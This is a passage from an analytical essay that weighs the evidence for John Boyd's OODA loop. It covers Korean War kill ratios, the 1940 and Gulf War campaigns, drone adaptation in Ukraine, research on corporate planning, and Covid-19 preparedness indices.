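But the Sabre also changed during the war, which complicates the comparison. The F-86E reached Korea in mid-1951 and the F-86F a year later. According to Robinson, both had a fully hydraulic control system that made them more responsive than the earlier F-86A. The elite Soviet divisions therefore faced many of the older Sabres, while their successors faced more of the newer ones. Some of the improvement from 1.4 to 9.1 may be due to the hydraulic controls that Boyd praised.

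The Americans also had equipment unrelated to canopies or controls. Their g-suits squeezed the legs and waist in a hard turn to keep blood in the upper body, so a pilot could withstand one or two more g before blacking out. Many of the later Sabres had a gunsight that measured range by radar. It often broke down, and Francis Gabreski, a leading ace of the Second World War, supposedly said that chewing gum on the windscreen would do as well. But younger pilots liked it because it helped an average marksman hit the target. The MiG pilots had neither device, and Werrell reports that the Soviets wanted to capture them more than anything else.

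American pilots shot down many MiGs without a dogfight by crossing into China and waiting above the airfields. Seidov calculates that almost half the MiGs that the 97th and 190th divisions lost between January and August 1952 were taking off or landing. Dolph Overton, an American pilot, sat at a radar station until he had worked out where the Chinese planes flew as they came in to land, then circled there and shot down five MiGs in four days. Werrell estimates that about half of the 40 Sabre aces claimed at least one victory over China.

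Robinson says these ambushes had nothing to do with the loop, and they certainly didn't involve quick reversals in a turning fight. Yet Overton studied his victims' routine and planned around it, which put him a step ahead of them, much as Hartmann had been ahead of his.

The MiG also had a fault, which the Soviets called *valezhka*, that sometimes made it flip over and spin at very high speed. American pilots reported 56 spinning MiGs in 1952 and 1953, and in 35 of those cases they saw the pilot bail out or the aircraft crash. Robinson uses the fault to explain why some Sabre pilots received credit for MiGs they had not fired at. Even if the Air Force counted all 35 as kills, they make up only about 4 per cent of the 800 claims. Some of the MiG pilots may also have lost control while trying to shake off a Sabre, in which case the Sabre deserves part of the credit.

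Moscow was hiding its part in the war, so it barred its pilots from crossing the coast or going near the front line, where the enemy might capture them. Seidov thinks many damaged American aircraft escaped by heading out to sea. This would have reduced American losses without anyone making faster decisions.

Boyd saw only the end of the air war. He arrived on 27 March 1953 and flew 29 missions. By then more Sabres had reached Korea, and the remaining Soviet pilots were avoiding combat because nobody wanted to be the last to die. Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, remembered the two sides as very evenly matched and thought they had fought to a draw in the first year. Robinson suspects that Boyd would never have seen an anomaly that needed explaining if he had served with Becker.

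Boyd could have answered most of the points about pilots. He counted training as part of orientation, so better-trained pilots went through the loop better. The loop would then explain both why the Sabres beat novices nine to one and why they barely beat veterans. But it would also fit almost any other kill ratio, so the ratio would no longer be evidence for it.

### Spiller's challenge and Boyd's reply

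Spiller had raised the problem in the early 1980s, in the critique on which Boyd wrote his note about the flight tests. Spiller wrote that nobody had openly challenged the "basic data" from Korea, but that classified information apparently might cast doubt on it. Boyd had told him in conversation that he knew of this information and did not think it damaged his view.

In the margin, Boyd attributed the information to the University of Chicago's work on the Korean War, but he did not defend the data. Robinson suggests two Chicago reports that Boyd might have meant. One, from 1954, was about the radar gunsight. The other, from 1955, repeated the 10-to-1 ratio but stressed that many of the MiGs had gone down without a Sabre opening fire. The note does not show which report he meant, or whether he meant either.

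Boyd quoted a ratio of 11 to 1 in a 1978 briefing. Robinson finds no ratio in Boyd's later briefings, although Boyd still argued in 1989 that the Sabre was the better aircraft when examined "through the OODA loop". He may have lost confidence in the number, but he never said so. Other writers kept using it for decades, including the strategist Colin Gray, who cited it in 1999 while praising the loop as a grand theory, and Richards, who repeated it in 2004.

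### An illustration, not a proof

Beakley defends Boyd in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* by arguing that Boyd was using an example he knew well to show that a better tempo creates a mismatch a pilot can exploit, not proposing a theory of air combat. This is a fair defence of the loop, but it means giving up Korea as proof. Beakley also weakens the defence a little by repeating that Boyd first described the loop to explain the difference in kills.

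Robinson asks why the Sabre's canopy and controls did not produce a lopsided kill ratio if the loop describes air combat. But those advantages need not have outweighed the MiG's. The MiG could still climb away from a fight, and its higher ceiling let its pilot choose when to start one, so the Sabre might well have been quicker in a turning battle without dominating the war. Five to one would also be a large advantage by most standards. The lower ratio removes a famous argument for Boyd's theory but is not enough to refute it, and there are better cases for the idea that being a step ahead wins fights.

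Historians could learn more from the Korean air war by studying the months between the arrival of the F-86E in mid-1951 and the departure of the elite Soviet divisions early the next year. If squadron records show which version of the Sabre each pilot was flying, historians could compare how the older and newer versions did against the same opponents. The two had much the same canopy but different controls. If the newer version did no better, Boyd's "power steering" probably mattered less than he thought.

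## Land campaigns from 1940 to Ukraine

Boyd took most of his evidence from land warfare. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 probably fits his theory better than any other campaign he used. The war in Ukraine, which began long after his death, shows what happens when both sides adapt quickly.

### Germany's defeat of France

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Allies had more tanks and guns than the Germans, so material strength does not explain the result.

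In the 1989 lecture that Brown and Osinga published, Boyd stressed the Germans' choice of route. Most German planners had wanted to make their main effort through Holland and Belgium, much as Germany had in 1914. General Erich von Manstein saw that the French were weak opposite the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south. He asked the tank commander Heinz Guderian whether armour could get through, and Guderian said it could. The northern attack then became a decoy. Boyd's lesson was that commanders should decide where to make their main effort by looking for the enemy's weakness, instead of just picking a unit and telling it to attack.

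The Allies sent their best mobile forces north to meet the decoy. German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May, sooner than French commanders had thought possible. The French division there planned a counterattack with tanks for that night but did not launch it until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. The delay is a clear example of the Germans operating inside the French loop. By 20 May the Germans had reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

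But the most important German decision, to attack through the Ardennes, came only after Manstein had argued for it for months and German staffs had tested it in war games in February. The French also planned deliberately, but they assumed that a large armoured force could not get through the Ardennes quickly, and they kept few reserves behind Sedan to respond if they were wrong. The campaign is good evidence for carrying out a plan fast and for preparing an alternative in case an assumption fails, but it does not show that improvising is better than planning.

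### Twelve successes and five failures

Boyd included the campaign in a table of "Blitz Results" in "Patterns of Conflict". He used "blitz" to mean an attack in which fast armoured columns break through at weak points and drive deep into the enemy's rear. He listed 12 successes and five failures, which are grouped here by attacker.

| Attacker | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Poland 1939; France 1940; Balkans 1941; Russia 1941; North Africa 1941–42; Russia, summer 1942; Russia, February–March 1943 | Russia, winter 1941–42; Russia, autumn and winter 1942–43; North Africa 1942; Russia, summer 1943; Ardennes, winter 1944–45 |
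| United States | Advance through France 1944 | None |
| Soviet Union | Manchuria 1945; Czechoslovakia 1968 | None |
| Israel | Middle East 1967; Middle East 1973 | None |

Of the 17 blitzes Boyd listed, 12 succeeded, or 71 per cent. This figure cannot show whether a blitz works better than other methods, because he listed only blitzes. He would have needed a second list of slow, methodical attacks, such as the British attack at El Alamein in October 1942, which broke the German front in Egypt after 12 days of heavy fighting. If about 70 per cent of those also succeeded, his table would not support an argument for speed.

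The score also depends on where Boyd divided the campaigns. He counted the invasion of Russia as a success in 1941 and a failure that winter, although the same army was trying to win the same war. He also split North Africa into a success and a failure, and apparently did the same with the summer 1942 offensive that ended at Stalingrad. If each pair counts as one failed campaign, Germany's record falls from seven successes and five failures to four successes and five failures. Boyd's labels are too short to show for certain which campaigns he meant. Slightly East of New's *The Day My Dad Shot Tito’s Dog* takes "Russia, summer 1942" to mean the German victory at Kerch in Crimea, which would make the record five successes and five failures.

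Many of the successes came against opponents who were weak or unready. Poland had not finished mobilising. According to the same article, the Japanese in Manchuria received the Soviet declaration of war about an hour before the Soviets invaded on three fronts. Two months of battle in Normandy had worn down the German army before the American advance through France. In 1968 the Czechoslovak government told its army not to resist.

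Boyd could answer that a blitz is meant to catch an enemy unready. That is a fair reply for Manchuria, but the Czechoslovak army would have stayed in its barracks however slowly the tanks came. Novelty also helped attackers. Boyd quoted the historian Cyril Falls, who wrote that German dive-bombers unsettled troops "unused to them", especially the weaker French divisions. Attackers can rely on that effect only until defenders get used to it.

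By 1943 Soviet commanders were familiar with blitz tactics. They predicted the German attack at Kursk that July. In the months beforehand they built successive belts of mines, trenches and anti-tank guns, with armoured reserves behind them, and the Germans never broke through.

In December 1944 the Germans again surprised the Allies by attacking through the Ardennes. This time the defenders had reserves and rushed them to the road junctions. General George Patton had told his staff to plan for turning his army north before his superiors asked for this, and he attacked three days after he met with them. The Allies were also far stronger than in 1940, so the comparison is rough, but Patton's quick response depended on those branch plans.

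In the 1989 lecture, Boyd instead blamed the German failures on Hitler, who he said had increasingly taken control of operations and made the command rigid. Every German officer he had asked told him that Hitler did not trust his commanders. This explanation is partly true, but those officers had an obvious reason to shift blame to Hitler after his death. Hitler had also interfered in the successful 1940 campaign, when he backed Manstein's plan despite senior generals' doubts. And if every failure of the blitz can be blamed on Hitler, no result in the table could have counted against Boyd's theory.

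### Robinson's charge and Brown's reply

In *The Blind Strategist*, Robinson argues that Boyd built his theory on dishonest history. German generals such as Guderian and Manstein wrote self-serving accounts after the war. So did Basil Liddell Hart, a British theorist who advocated an "indirect approach" to war and tried to claim credit for the blitzkrieg. Robinson says Boyd trusted them all. In 1979 and 1980 Boyd and his colleagues questioned two German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, at conferences in the United States. The generals contradicted many of the group's ideas, and Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring their answers.

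Brown replied with evidence from the archives. In a recording from about 1986, Boyd called Liddell Hart's best-known book "a lot of garbage" and its author a "chiropractor of war". In the 1989 lecture, he named Liddell Hart six times, Sun Tzu 37 times and the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz 46 times. Brown also objected that Robinson relied on a recording from 1978, before the conferences. The archives hold 33 slide versions of "Patterns of Conflict", several from after 1980, and 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings, all from after 1980.

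Brown has the better argument about Liddell Hart, at least for the later years. He also has the better argument on whether Boyd knowingly misled his audiences. To support that charge, Robinson would have needed to examine what Boyd told them after 1980. The insults of 1986 are weaker evidence about what Boyd had absorbed from Liddell Hart when Boyd started. Even in 1989, Boyd used an interview with a German field marshal from one of Liddell Hart's books, calling it "one of the few good things" in the book.

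Robinson has a better case than Brown on the German generals. Brown concedes that the generals' answers at the conferences raise "entirely valid questions" about the theory. Brown shows that Boyd kept making new versions, but he names no passage that Boyd rewrote because of what Balck or Mellenthin told him.

The lecture that Brown and Osinga later published also supports Robinson here. To show that a weaker force can attack, Boyd repeated Balck's own story of using three divisions to roll up the front of 11 Soviet divisions in Hungary. Boyd was not sure whether this had happened in 1944 or 1945. He also told his audience that German commanders gave their orders orally and wrote them up afterwards, so the written versions "may not read too honestly", but he was less suspicious of what the same commanders told him in person.

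The historian Rob Ehlers, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, agrees that Boyd refused to change many of his views when new evidence appeared. But he thinks Robinson goes too far in claiming that the German army performed poorly above the level of the single battle, since it won campaign after campaign until it invaded Russia.

Ehlers's more important point for Boyd's theory is that German commanders aimed to encircle and destroy enemy armies, and that disrupting enemy headquarters was usually a bonus. If so, France fell in 1940 at least partly because it had lost its best troops, and its commanders' confusion explains less of the defeat than Boyd thought.

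### Boyd's influence on the Marines and the Army

Boyd's influence on the US Marine Corps is well documented. General Alfred Gray took command of the 2nd Marine Division in 1981 and made manoeuvre warfare its official doctrine. The OODA loop was the first concept his officers had to master. He ran exercises in which the opposing side could do as it liked. After Gray became head of the Marine Corps, he had Captain John Schmitt write a short manual, *Warfighting*, published in 1989. Schmitt worked with Boyd's slides at hand, often telephoned him and cited him.

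Even so, Boyd did not convert the Marines alone. Gray had used mobility and surprise in Vietnam years before he heard Boyd speak, and so had Michael Wyly, the officer who brought Boyd in to lecture at the Marines' school in Quantico. Boyd gave them a theory and a vocabulary for what they already wanted to do, but Wyly later wrote that he and his allies would have kept fighting for a new style without him.

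Boyd's influence on the Army is harder to establish. In 1976 the Army adopted a doctrine called active defense, which relied on firepower to stop a larger Soviet force in Europe. Many officers disliked it, and in 1982 the Army replaced it with AirLand Battle, a more offensive doctrine that it revised in 1986. Hammond writes in his introduction to Boyd's briefings that Boyd often talked with two of the generals behind the change, Donn Starry and Huba Wass de Czege.

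In *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin*, Army major Holm (2021) compared the two AirLand Battle manuals with Boyd's work and found many shared concepts, including initiative and surprise. But the manuals contain neither the OODA loop nor Boyd's idea of breaking an enemy into parts that no longer cooperate. Holm concludes that Boyd influenced the doctrine directly and indirectly, but notes that earlier researchers had tried and failed to show that he caused any of it. The Army's writers had read much of the same history and theory as Boyd, so the similarities do not prove that they took their ideas from him.

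The Army also made synchronisation, the close timing of different forces, central to AirLand Battle. According to Hammond, this worried Boyd. The doctrine was therefore a compromise, and its later success or failure is only partial evidence for or against his theory. The Marines' adoption of the theory doesn't show that it is right either, since the French army had also been confident in its doctrine.

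### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with about six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting. Two corps moved secretly west during the bombing and then swept round the Iraqi flank. Hammond reports that Boyd was pleased when commanders and news anchors credited the victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle".

Some admirers credit Boyd with the plan itself because he knew Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense. Cheney had been part of the reform movement as a congressman, and Hammond writes that Boyd visited him "with some frequency" before the war. The visits show that Boyd had access to Cheney, but not what he advised or whether it changed anything. The flanking move also had much older precedents. A 1991 commentary in the Los Angeles Times compared it to Napoleon's turning movements at Marengo and Ulm and to the Prussian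 victory at Sedan in 1870.

The coalition lost remarkably few soldiers in the war. According to Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, 240 of its 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. That rate is less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France, all campaigns Boyd had listed as successes. Every published forecast of the coalition's losses had been at least three times too high.

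Biddle rejects the popular explanations that the coalition avoided a costly frontal assault by going round the Iraqi defences, and that bombing had already destroyed the Iraqis' tanks or their will to fight. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought back from prepared positions and counterattacked.

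At 73 Easting, one American troop of nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles attacked through a sandstorm. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one American vehicle.

Boyd's explanation fits the battle of 73 Easting poorly. The Guard division there had moved into its blocking position on 24 February, two days before the Americans reached it. Its commanders had noticed the danger and responded in time, but the Americans still destroyed the division. The secret move to the west did leave the Iraqi army as a whole reacting late, and it probably shortened the war. It does not explain why so few Americans died in a head-on fight with troops who were waiting for them.

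Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes and new American technology multiplied each other's effects. Technology alone can't explain the losses, because the Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's thermal sights or newer armour, and still lost fewer tanks than the Army. A gap in skill alone can't explain them either, because other armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so lopsidedly.

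Biddle tested the combination with a detailed computer reconstruction of 73 Easting that let researchers change the conditions and rerun the battle. The result depends on how well the simulation represents combat, and other scholars disputed his argument. But he compared several explanations using the same evidence, which Boyd's admirers have rarely done.

Boyd's supporters could cite the half of Biddle's explanation that concerns training, since Boyd also valued training above equipment. The half about equipment fits their views less well, because the tank that did so well at 73 Easting was the M1, which the reformers had opposed.

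Ehlers finds more of Boyd's ideas in the air campaign, where aircraft bypassed Iraqi strengths and disrupted command and supply. He thinks synchronisation dominated the ground attack, and that both campaigns also aimed to destroy Iraqi forces. The war is reasonable evidence for AirLand Battle as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much Boyd's part of the doctrine contributed.

### Ukraine: adapting while the enemy adapts

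Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 2023 Ukraine tried a familiar kind of offensive, concentrating tanks, infantry and artillery to surprise the Russians and break up their defence, but it failed.

Conditions in Ukraine make it hard for a fast attack to paralyse the defender. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) that drones and other sensors make surprise difficult. He found that Ukrainian troops often lay mines along a likely route while the Russians are still assembling. Long-range weapons destroy vital vehicles, such as those that clear minefields, before they reach the front. Defenders then strike the supply lines behind the attackers, who lose momentum before they can exploit a breakthrough.

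HCSS's *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026), a Dutch study of adaptation in the war, likewise describes the old line of contact as a "kill zone". Attackers there gain less from deciding quickly, because the defenders have seen them coming.

In Ukraine, both armies have kept changing their equipment. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, estimated that each side was developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually took a few months, and sometimes a few weeks. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, reports both estimates. They are judgements by informed observers, not averages from dated records, and they may mix small software changes with entirely new weapons.

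Jamming shows how the cycle works. An ordinary drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, so defenders learned to jam the link. Engineers then connected some drones to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukrainian engineers are refining these cables, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, and Watling describes Russian troops using the same kind of drone. Each step gave one side a temporary advantage, but both sides ended up using the same ideas.

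How long an advantage lasts depends on how quickly the opponent responds. Suppose one side introduces a new drone every eight weeks and the other needs six weeks to counter it. The first side is ahead for six weeks out of every eight. If the other side learns to respond in two weeks, the first side is ahead for only two weeks out of eight, even though it is inventing as fast as before. The number of drones also matters, because a few hundred may achieve little before the enemy learns to counter them.

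Ukrainian engineers work closely with private developers and constantly modify their designs. According to GIS Reports, captured equipment and intercepted messages suggest that Russia innovates more slowly but mass-produces designs once they have proved effective. Larger-scale production can therefore offset much of the advantage of faster innovation.

Watling describes roughly this pattern. In 2024 Ukraine greatly expanded drone production, partly to make up for shortages of soldiers and other weapons. It created a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which it could systematically attack Russian forces. The Russians copied Ukrainian drone tactics, which reduced Ukraine's advantage, and began hunting the drone pilots. They also sent soldiers forward in groups of two to five, under sheeting that hid them from heat sensors, to slip through the thinly held Ukrainian line.

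Watling adds that Ukraine made the Russians' task easier by relying on fewer kinds of weapons. This supports Boyd's claim that rapidity needs variety, and shows that a side can adapt quickly and still become predictable.

Russia matched much of what Ukraine gained by adapting, but Ukraine would probably have lost far more ground if it had stopped adapting while Russia continued. When both sides learn at similar speeds, learning may be necessary to avoid defeat but not enough to win.

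Russia suddenly lost an advantage on 1 February 2026, when the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War reports in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block quickly weakened Russian strikes on distant Ukrainian supply routes, but the institute did not expect it to stop attacks closer to the front. Russia had been developing longer-range glide bombs and alternative communication networks since late 2025, so it already had partial substitutes.

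Ukraine has also created problems that Russia cannot solve by copying. In RUSI's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), Justin Bronk explains that Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia forced the Russians to spread out their air defences. That left fewer near the front, which made it easier for Ukraine to hit targets at medium range. This is closer to what Boyd had in mind than the race to improve drones, because every Russian response to one threat leaves Russia more exposed to the other.

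Much of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Watling worked mainly with Ukrainian units. The Australian Army Research Centre interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and people from the defence industry for its study, which found that drones had sped up adaptation between 2024 and mid-2026. These sources may be more candid than the German generals Boyd relied on, but they too have a stake in how others see their war.

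Watling also chose to study Ukrainian assault units that had been unusually successful, which raises the same problem as Boyd's table. These units adapt constantly, but they attack according to a deliberate plan. They first cut a small area off from supplies and support, then wear down the defenders, and only then send troops in. A typical operation has about seven phases and takes five to ten days.

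Russia has found it much easier to copy drones than to improve its soldiers. Watling calls its reliance on poorly trained infantry a maladaptation, because it keeps using up soldiers who might have gained experience. In RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026), he says Russian forces still struggle to combine different arms in complicated manoeuvres because the soldiers lack the training to understand their orders. This weakness was already plain in the first weeks of the war, nearly four years earlier.

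## Planning and improvisation in firms and epidemics

Boyd had no matching set of slow campaigns to compare with his fast ones. Researchers who study companies and epidemics have many more cases, including failures. But they can't run experiments on whole firms or countries, so nearly all their evidence is correlational.

### Fast decisions in eight computer firms

In the mid-1980s the market for small computers was changing so quickly that information was often obsolete before managers could use it. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) compared eight firms in this industry. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every senior manager, asking mainly about dates and events, and traced one or two major decisions at each firm from the first deliberate step to the final commitment. Four firms took six weeks to four months to decide, and the other four took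 6 to 18 months.

Eisenhardt found that managers who decided quickly considered more options and did more analysis, contrary to what many researchers at the time assumed. The fast teams often used more information than the slow ones, but it was about the present, such as daily orders, cash and competitors' moves. Managers at Omicron, one of the slow firms (all the names are pseudonyms), spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

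The fast teams also considered more alternatives, usually three or four at once. The slow teams considered two, and most took up the second only after the first had failed. At Presidential, managers explored one product for nine months, and when it fell through, they needed another five to find a replacement. Zap, which was running short of cash, negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice.

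Zap's alternatives were effectively branch plans, and its managers also set milestones that would trigger the share sale. Triumph's managers took six weeks to choose a new strategy and a new product, schedule three launches, rewrite the budget and prepare for the worst case. The fast teams therefore planned a good deal, but they kept their planning short and close to current operations; Promise's whole strategy fitted on three pages.

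Concentrating power did not make firms faster either. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a new product for most of a year, and then the rest of the team rejected it. At the fast firms, everyone had a say, and the chief executive decided if they could not agree.

Eisenhardt calls her evidence that speed improved performance "tenuous". Zap and Forefront did very well, while Neutron went bankrupt within a year and Presidential's sales fell by 30 per cent. But success may also cause speed, because managers of a healthy firm may find it easier to agree than managers choosing between bad options. Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from the same eight firms, so those firms can't also serve as an independent test. She also timed only the decisions, and a firm that chooses a product in six weeks may still need two years to build it.

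Because the four fast firms also planned more concretely than the slow ones, the study can't separate the benefit of speed from the benefit of planning. It does show that managers can combine speed with planning.

### Larger samples of firms

Management scholars had an argument similar to the one over Boyd. Igor Ansoff defended formal planning in both stable and unstable markets. Henry Mintzberg thought good strategies usually emerge from small steps and learning, especially when conditions are changing.

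In 1999 Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt published a survey of planning at 656 firms, meant to settle the dispute. They concluded that good planning includes both formal plans and step-by-step adjustment. Firms in unstable markets had better-developed planning skills than firms in stable ones and were more willing to change their plans. Planning was associated with better performance only at firms that had been planning for at least four years.

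Planning may take years to learn, as Brews and Hunt thought. But firms that do badly may also give up planning, which would leave mostly successful firms among the long-term planners. Brews and Hunt couldn't distinguish between these explanations with a survey of this kind. They measured how firms planned and how willing the firms were to revise their plans, but not how quickly the firms responded to events.

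George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. Planning and performance had a modest average correlation of 0.23, or 0.26 when each study counted once. At 0.23, differences in planning account for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The correlation was about as strong in public bodies as in companies.

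The true figure may be smaller. Most of the studies used the same survey to measure both planning and performance, so managers who were generally pleased with their organisation could have rated both highly. Studies that used more than one source of data found correlations about 0.16 lower, other things being equal. One of two statistical tests also suggested that journals had published too few studies with weak results. The link was strongest when performance meant achieving the organisation's goals, a measure that slightly favours planners because setting clear goals is part of planning.

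George and colleagues conclude that the main criticisms of strategic planning lack empirical support. This goes too far, because a positive average effect doesn't show that planning works equally well everywhere. But planning also seems to help in uncertain conditions. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2023), a larger analysis of 183 samples, reports a stronger link between planning and performance in organisations facing high uncertainty, although the result depends on how researchers measured both. *Planning and performance in teams* also reports a positive average effect, of 0.31 across 1,885 teams.

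These results are evidence against the view that adaptable organisations shouldn't bother to plan. They don't show that firms should stick to their plans, because a firm that rewrites its plan every month can score as highly for formal planning as one that never changes it.

### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. Its 140 questions fell into six categories, which were prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment, including the quality of government. The average score was 40.2. The United States had the highest score, 83.5, and by the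 end of 2020 it had reported about 350,000 deaths from Covid-19, more than any other country.

One country's failure is weak evidence against an index of 195 countries, but early comparisons across countries were also discouraging. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. Once the researchers adjusted for age and other differences, the score was not a useful predictor of deaths. Each additional percentage point of the population over 65 was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

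Haider and colleagues also tried to measure speed by counting the days from 31 December 2019 to the first confirmed case in the 26 countries that had reported one by 20 February. The number of travellers likely to have brought the virus from China explained most of the differences, and the preparedness score explained very little more. But nobody knew when the first infected traveller had reached each country. A country that found its first case on 25 January might have missed the virus for two weeks or detected it the day it arrived. The study therefore could not measure what Brehmer called the information delay, and it is weak evidence about how quickly prepared countries respond.

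Results also changed with the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus reached some countries months before others, so the early figures partly reflect which countries were hit first. The later figures also reflect vaccination, which was unavailable in the first wave.

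### Correcting the death counts

Two other problems made well-prepared countries look worse than they were. They tended to have older populations, and they counted their dead more completely.

Suppose a disease kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. About 1.1 per cent of those infected will die in a country where 20 per cent of people are over 65, compared with about 0.35 per cent in a country where only 5 per cent are. The death rate among infected people is about three times as high in the older country, even if both countries respond equally well.

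Differences in how fully countries counted deaths were larger still. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that rich countries reported about 75 per cent of their Covid-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 per cent. They then compare index scores with deaths in the first 300 days, before vaccines were widespread. All the figures below allow for differences in national income.

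| Measure of deaths | Difference for a country with a 10 per cent higher score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 9 per cent more | 2 per cent fewer to 22 per cent more |
| Estimated total | 1 per cent fewer | 11 per cent fewer to 10 per cent more |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | 10 per cent fewer | 19 per cent fewer to no difference |

The two corrections matter about equally, and together they reverse the result. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) had already made the same corrections and also linked higher scores to lower mortality.

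These findings warrant caution. Both papers have an author from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Jennifer Nuzzo, another author of both, helped write the index. More importantly, the corrected counts come from a statistical model. The 2024 team found that well-prepared countries had counted their deaths more completely when compared with that model's estimates of excess deaths, but not when compared with estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. The team also used scores from the 2021 edition of the index, which may reflect steps that countries took after the pandemic began.

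Other researchers suspect that the index mostly measures wealth and good government. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier trends. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. After the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant.

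Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect. When Ledesma's team divided a larger set of countries into four income groups, higher scores were associated with 9 to 22 per cent fewer deaths in every group, though no group's result was conclusive on its own. The consistent direction suggests that wealth does not fully explain the association.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries, also allowed for age and income but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. Trust was a better predictor, and infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Geography can also matter more than preparation. According to PHCC, a public health research group in New Zealand, the index predicted mortality well for most countries but not for islands, which could close their borders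 more easily. Together, the studies suggest that preparedness probably helps modestly, but they do not prove it.

The scores for separate categories tell us more about the choice between sensing and planning than the total score does. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to lower mortality. The response category, which includes emergency plans, was not. The 2024 paper reports a similar result for the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that 96 countries had completed by 2020. A 10 per cent higher score for detection was associated with 27 per cent fewer deaths, compared with 4 per cent fewer for response, and the 4 per cent figure could easily be due to chance.

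This gives some support for investing in sensing, but countries with good laboratories usually have good plans as well, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Assessors can also check whether a laboratory works more easily than whether officials will follow a plan. None of these studies measured how long the responses took.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's experience shows in more detail how preparation can save time. In 2015 a traveller brought back Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors diagnosed it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, so people kept going to them.

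Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone locations and card payments, and required the government to publish where infected people had been. Another reform let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency, without the full normal review. In December 2019 officials held an exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, officials asked more than 20 medical companies to produce tests. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February. Two weeks later doctors discovered a large outbreak in the city of Daegu, and the country was soon testing more than 10,000 people a day. New infections peaked at about 900 a day at the end of February and fell to around 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

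Some of the response was improvised. Doctors set up drive-through testing sites within days. When Daegu ran out of hospital beds and patients died waiting at home, officials turned training centres and dormitories into clinics for people with mild symptoms, which freed beds for the seriously ill.

The United States confirmed its first case at almost the same time as South Korea and also had a law for approving tests in an emergency. But the government's test kit was faulty, and until 29 February the emergency rules kept many laboratories from using their own tests. The law alone was evidently not enough. South Korean officials had also rehearsed with their law in mind, and they brought in manufacturers before they needed large numbers of tests.

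By the end of 2020 South Korea had reported about 17 deaths per million people, compared with more than 1,000 in the United States. The reforms do not explain all of this difference. South Koreans were also quick to wear masks, and the government quarantined travellers. Canada created a national public health agency after an outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, in 2003. It had the highest score in the Joint External Evaluation, yet it reported about 400 deaths per million. People also cite South Korea because it did well, much as Boyd chose his campaigns.

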